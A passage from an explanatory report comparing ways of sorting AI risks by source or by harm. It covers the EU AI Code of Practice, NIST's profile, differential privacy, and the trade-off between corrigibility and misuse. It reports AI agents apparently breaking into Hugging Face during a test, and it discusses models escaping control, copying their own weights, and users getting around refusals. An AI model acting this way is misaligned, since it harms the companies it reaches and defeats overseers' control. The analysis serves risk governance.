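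The timing is also hard to classify, because a test normally counts as pre-deployment, but these agents affected a real company while the test was still running. The domain could be AI that pursues its own goals, or it could be attacks on AI systems and the tools for developing them, since Hugging Face provides such tools. A coder who saw only the word "cyberattack" might choose malicious actors, which would wrongly imply that a human criminal was responsible.

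Whether the break-in was a harm depends on how harm is defined. Abercrombie's list includes operational harm to a business, which would cover the disruption of investigating and repairing a breach. Someone who defines harm as damage would record the break-in as a hazard until she knew what the agents had altered, copied or destroyed.

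## Which way of sorting better guides prevention and law

A disputed label does little damage in a database, but it can matter much more when a developer has to choose a safeguard or a court has to decide who is liable. People who sort risks by source expect the source of a danger to show what would stop it, and Shah and colleagues chose their four categories for that reason. This holds for some safeguards but not others, and the rules that developers now follow mostly use both source and harm.

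### Fixing a risk at its origin

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues listed 21 risks of language models, then described six points at which those risks arise as people build and use a model.

| Point of origin | What can go wrong | Measures that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model picks up prejudice, abuse or private facts | Select, redact and document the text |
| Robustness | The model reveals secrets from its training data | Training methods that protect privacy |
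| Structure and training process | The model learns which words go together more easily than which statements are true | Joint action against misinformation by companies, governments and others |
| Computing cost | Training and running the model use energy and water | Efficient hardware, renewable energy |
| Intentional use | Somebody uses the model to do harm | Restricted access, publication norms, regulation |
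| Access to applications | Products serve some languages and incomes better than others | Training data and designs that serve more groups |

Only "intentional use" is close to one of the four sources, misuse. The other five are places where somebody could intervene, regardless of what anyone knew or intended. Grouping risks this way can save work because carefully filtering the training data may reduce prejudice, abuse and leaks at once.

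But Weidinger and colleagues warn that the origin of a risk is "not a direct guide" to the best measure against it. There are often several possible measures, and one that acts later in the process can be easier to carry out than one that acts at the origin.

Suppose a chatbot gives a stranger a woman's home address, which was in its training data. The developer could prevent this at the source by removing private details from the text before training. A model that wasn't trained on the address can't repeat it, even if someone steals the model. But the developer would have to find private details in an enormous collection of text, and software can't always tell a home address from a shop's. If the leak comes to light after release, the developer may also have to retrain the model.

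Another option is to leave the address in the data but use differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. In its simplest form, a training method *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

The developer chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more protection. If ε is 0.1, including the woman's record can make any result at most 11% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.11. This protects her even if nobody recognised the address as private. But if the address appears in 50 records, the limit rises to e^5, so those records could make a result about 148 times as likely, which guarantees almost nothing. The method also adds noise to the training, which usually makes the model less accurate.

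A third option is to restrict who can use the model and for what, or to filter its answers. A filter that blocks home addresses would probably be ready long before a new model. Redacting her own record wouldn't stop the model from correctly inferring her address from other people's data, but the filter would block that answer too. But someone who steals the model's weights can run it without the filter.

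Weidinger and colleagues suggest using several of these measures in parallel. The developer needs to know the source to decide whether redaction is worth the effort, but can install the filter without knowing it. Knowing the source therefore helps most with measures that act on the source, and much less with those that come between the model and the victim.

### When one remedy makes another danger worse

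Knowing the source matters more when a remedy for one source makes another more dangerous. For example, humanity could permanently lose control of its future if a misaligned AGI takes power for itself, or if a few people use an obedient AGI to take power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss a safety goal called corrigibility, people's ability to correct an AI system, including by changing its goals. Corrigibility helps against misalignment because designers who gave the system a bad goal can replace that goal. But a dictator who gets hold of the system can replace its goals too. A system that nobody could redirect would be harder for a dictator to misuse, but more dangerous if its original goals were bad.

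Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a similar conflict in some current training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers usually want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make it more useful to everyone, including terrorists, while harmlessness is supposed to make it refuse terrorists' requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this protection fragile, because users keep finding prompts that get around it and a small amount of further training can remove it.

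The danger also depends on who can use each technique. Anyone who can prompt a model can try to get around its refusals, but retraining it requires more access. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, so it requires access to the model's internals. Usually only the developer has that access, unless it publishes the weights or someone steals them.

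One objection is that an AI system aligned with everyone's interests wouldn't help one group dominate the rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this in principle, but companies have strong reasons to align a system with its users or themselves instead. Their argument also compares a system that people can direct with one that nobody can, and hardly anyone would leave an AGI misaligned just to make it useless to criminals. A more practical conclusion is that developers who make a model more obedient should improve its protection against misuse at the same time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative".

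They are more optimistic about laws and institutions. Independent risk assessments before release, clearer liability, identity checks on customers and less competitive pressure could plausibly reduce both dangers. They also see no clear reason why a measure that works well against one should worsen the other. If so, legislators, unlike engineers, can often act without knowing which source is the bigger threat. Publishing a model's weights may be an exception. It helps independent researchers study safety and may prevent power from concentrating, but it also gives criminals a copy that nobody can take back.

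### Types and sources in the EU Code

The European Union has a detailed scheme that separates harms from sources. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out how to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary, but signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following it. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to CSET, the code's safety and security chapter is the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

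The Act's definition of "systemic risk" already combines source and harm. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, derives three conditions from it. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread widely from one company or product to others. Severe harm from an old, weak model would therefore fail the first condition, and an impressive new ability that affects hardly anyone would fail the second.

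Appendix 1 of the chapter then has four parts.

| Part | Number of entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | 5 | Risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Nature of the risk | 3 essential and 6 contributing characteristics | How fast it develops; whether anyone can reverse it |
| Sources of risk | 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources | Hacking skills; misalignment; access to tools |
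| Specified risks | 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |

A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and an affordance is something that a model's setup or surroundings allow it to do. The types of risk are close to a list of harms, since they name what people could lose. The sources are more detailed than the categories of misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risk, but include much of the same content. Misalignment, unreliability and discriminatory bias are propensities, while the number and motivation of malicious actors belong to the third group.

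The list of 37 sources includes conflict between AI models but not competition between developers. The list isn't exhaustive, and the Code is a set of commitments for individual companies, which can't end a race on their own. The separation between harms and sources is also imperfect, because one of the listed capabilities, the ability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", is a source described by its harm.

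Measure 2.1 of the Code, reproduced online in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets the order in which companies use these lists. The developer first lists possible risks using the five types, then analyses the nature and sources of each, and then decides which are systemic. It also writes scenarios, similar to Chin's paths, for how each of these risks could come about. So the developer starts with what could be damaged and works back to the model.

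Every signatory must examine the four specified risks, whatever its own search finds. None of their headings mentions a victim or a loss. The CBRN heading covers both attacks and accidents, so it includes misuse and mistakes. "Loss of control" is an event that, under the Code, may result from misalignment, deception or self-improvement, among other things. The Code therefore uses broad harm categories to search for risks, but the dangers it treats as most urgent have headings closer to hazards.

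### Twelve risks and four kinds of measure

American guidance is less systematic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary guide, the Generative AI Profile, for organisations that build or use generative AI. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the profile covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions for managing them.

The 12 headings are as mixed as Weidinger's. "Data privacy" and "environmental impacts" name things that can be damaged. "Confabulation" is a system failure in which the model produces false content. "Human-AI configuration" concerns how people and machines work together, and "CBRN information or capabilities" names something the model might give an attacker.

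The suggested actions are mostly divided by type of measure rather than by harm or source. Most concern governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and disclosure of incidents, because the public working group that informed the profile focused on these four subjects. One measure can address many risks. For example, before releasing a model, a company can test it for prejudice, false medical advice and instructions for making weapons.

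Content provenance, a record of where content came from, can include a label that marks a picture as AI-generated. Such a label can help viewers both when someone made the picture to deceive them and when someone shared it carelessly. But it would have done little for the Spanish schoolgirls whose classmates made nude images of them, because such images can humiliate someone even when everybody knows they are fake. Sorting by harm shows this limit more clearly than sorting by source.

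People who write technical standards have also tried starting from sources. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues sources of risk together with ways to manage them. This arrangement suits an engineer looking for a safeguard, but someone who has suffered a loss would have to work out its cause before finding the relevant entry.

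### A developer's two kinds of policy

AI companies usually have one policy for catastrophic risks and another for everyday use. A frontier safety policy sets out what the company will do as its models gain dangerous abilities, while a usage policy sets out what customers may not do.

Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks has nearly the same four headings as the EU Code's specified risks. So does METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy for an imaginary developer, which draws mainly on a draft of the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) sets Measure 2.1 beside several companies' frontier policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. (Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.)

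Anthropic sorts everyday problems by harm and catastrophic risks by source, but each policy needs both approaches. A usage policy can only bind users, so all its rules address one source, the customer's conduct, and thinking about harm helps the company decide what to forbid. A frontier policy focuses on a model's abilities, which the company chooses because they could lead to catastrophic harm.

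The fraud against the pensioner belongs under the usage policy, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing letter and the loss of one man's savings is far below the scale of a catastrophe. An AI system that tried to escape its developer's control wouldn't break the usage policy if no customer had asked it to. A company with only one of the two policies would miss one of these cases.

### Duties that start from harm

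Compensation starts from harm, because a court can't compensate somebody who has lost nothing. But in most legal systems the pensioner would also have to connect his loss to somebody's fault, a broken contract or a defective product. This source largely determines who has to pay him, though how much he can claim depends largely on the harm.

Similarly, a person harmed by a decision has grounds to challenge it, but may need to know the source of the harm to succeed. Weidinger and colleagues point out that if nobody can explain how a language model works, a victim of discrimination may be unable to get an explanation for it, and so may be unable to seek recourse.

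Under the EU Code, developers must also report serious incidents, and the deadline depends on what happened.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

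The same deadlines apply to misuse, misalignment and mistakes. The first report covers the harm, the victims and the chain of events, as far as the company knows them. The root-cause analysis can come as late as the final report, which is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

However, the five-day limit starts only when the company learns that its model was involved, so even a duty based on harm can depend on identifying part of the source. If the limit applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, it would have started when OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

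The deadlines don't follow the severity of the harm either. A company has five days to report a theft of model weights, which may not yet have hurt anyone, and ten to report a death. The Code doesn't explain the difference, but a quick warning about a stolen model can still prevent harm.

### Duties that start before any harm

Duties to design AI systems safely can't wait for harm, so one would expect them to start from a source. Under the AI Act, some start from neither. The duties that Golpayegani and colleagues designed their vocabulary for apply to a list of high-risk applications. Software for choosing whom to hire can come under these rules because of its purpose, before anyone knows whether it discriminates or why. (Not all of the Act's obligations applied as of July 2026.)

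The person with a duty to prevent a danger need not be its source. Weidinger and colleagues argue that developers of language models bear much of the responsibility for reducing risks, partly because few others have the access, skill and computing power to find the problems. This is a reason to require developers to protect people from fraudsters who use their models, even if the fraudsters are entirely to blame.

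The clearest test of the division between harm and source is a duty that begins when a model reaches a certain capability. For each of the four specified risks, signatories of the EU Code must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and describe in advance the safeguards each tier would require. A developer that judges a risk unacceptable can't proceed until it has made the risk acceptable, which may mean keeping the model off the market or withdrawing it.

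Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can break into the computers that control a power station. Nobody has lost electricity, so a list of past harms would not include this risk. Nobody has misused the model either, and it may have no tendency to attack anything on its own. Its hacking ability is a source in the Code's sense, but the developer has to act before it knows whether that ability would cause harm through misuse, misalignment or a mistake.

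Some safeguards will work against more than one source of risk. The Code's definition of "insider threats" includes hostile operations by employees and by AI models, so the developer has to consider both a spy who copies the weights and a model that copies itself. Strict control over access to the weights could stop either.

Harm still matters in this example because the developer has to estimate how likely and how severe the damage would be. That is why the ability to break into a power station counts for more than the ability to write poetry. The developer also has to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and its risks, normally before putting the model on the market. Unlike incident reports, these model reports are due even if nothing has gone wrong, so reporting can't be assigned entirely to sorting by harm.

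The AI Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. This threshold doesn't directly measure harm or capability, but a developer can calculate the number of operations before it knows what the model can do. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned in 2025 that the threshold might soon cover too many models. They had written the chapter for about five to 15 companies, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update it and to consider thresholds based on what models can do.
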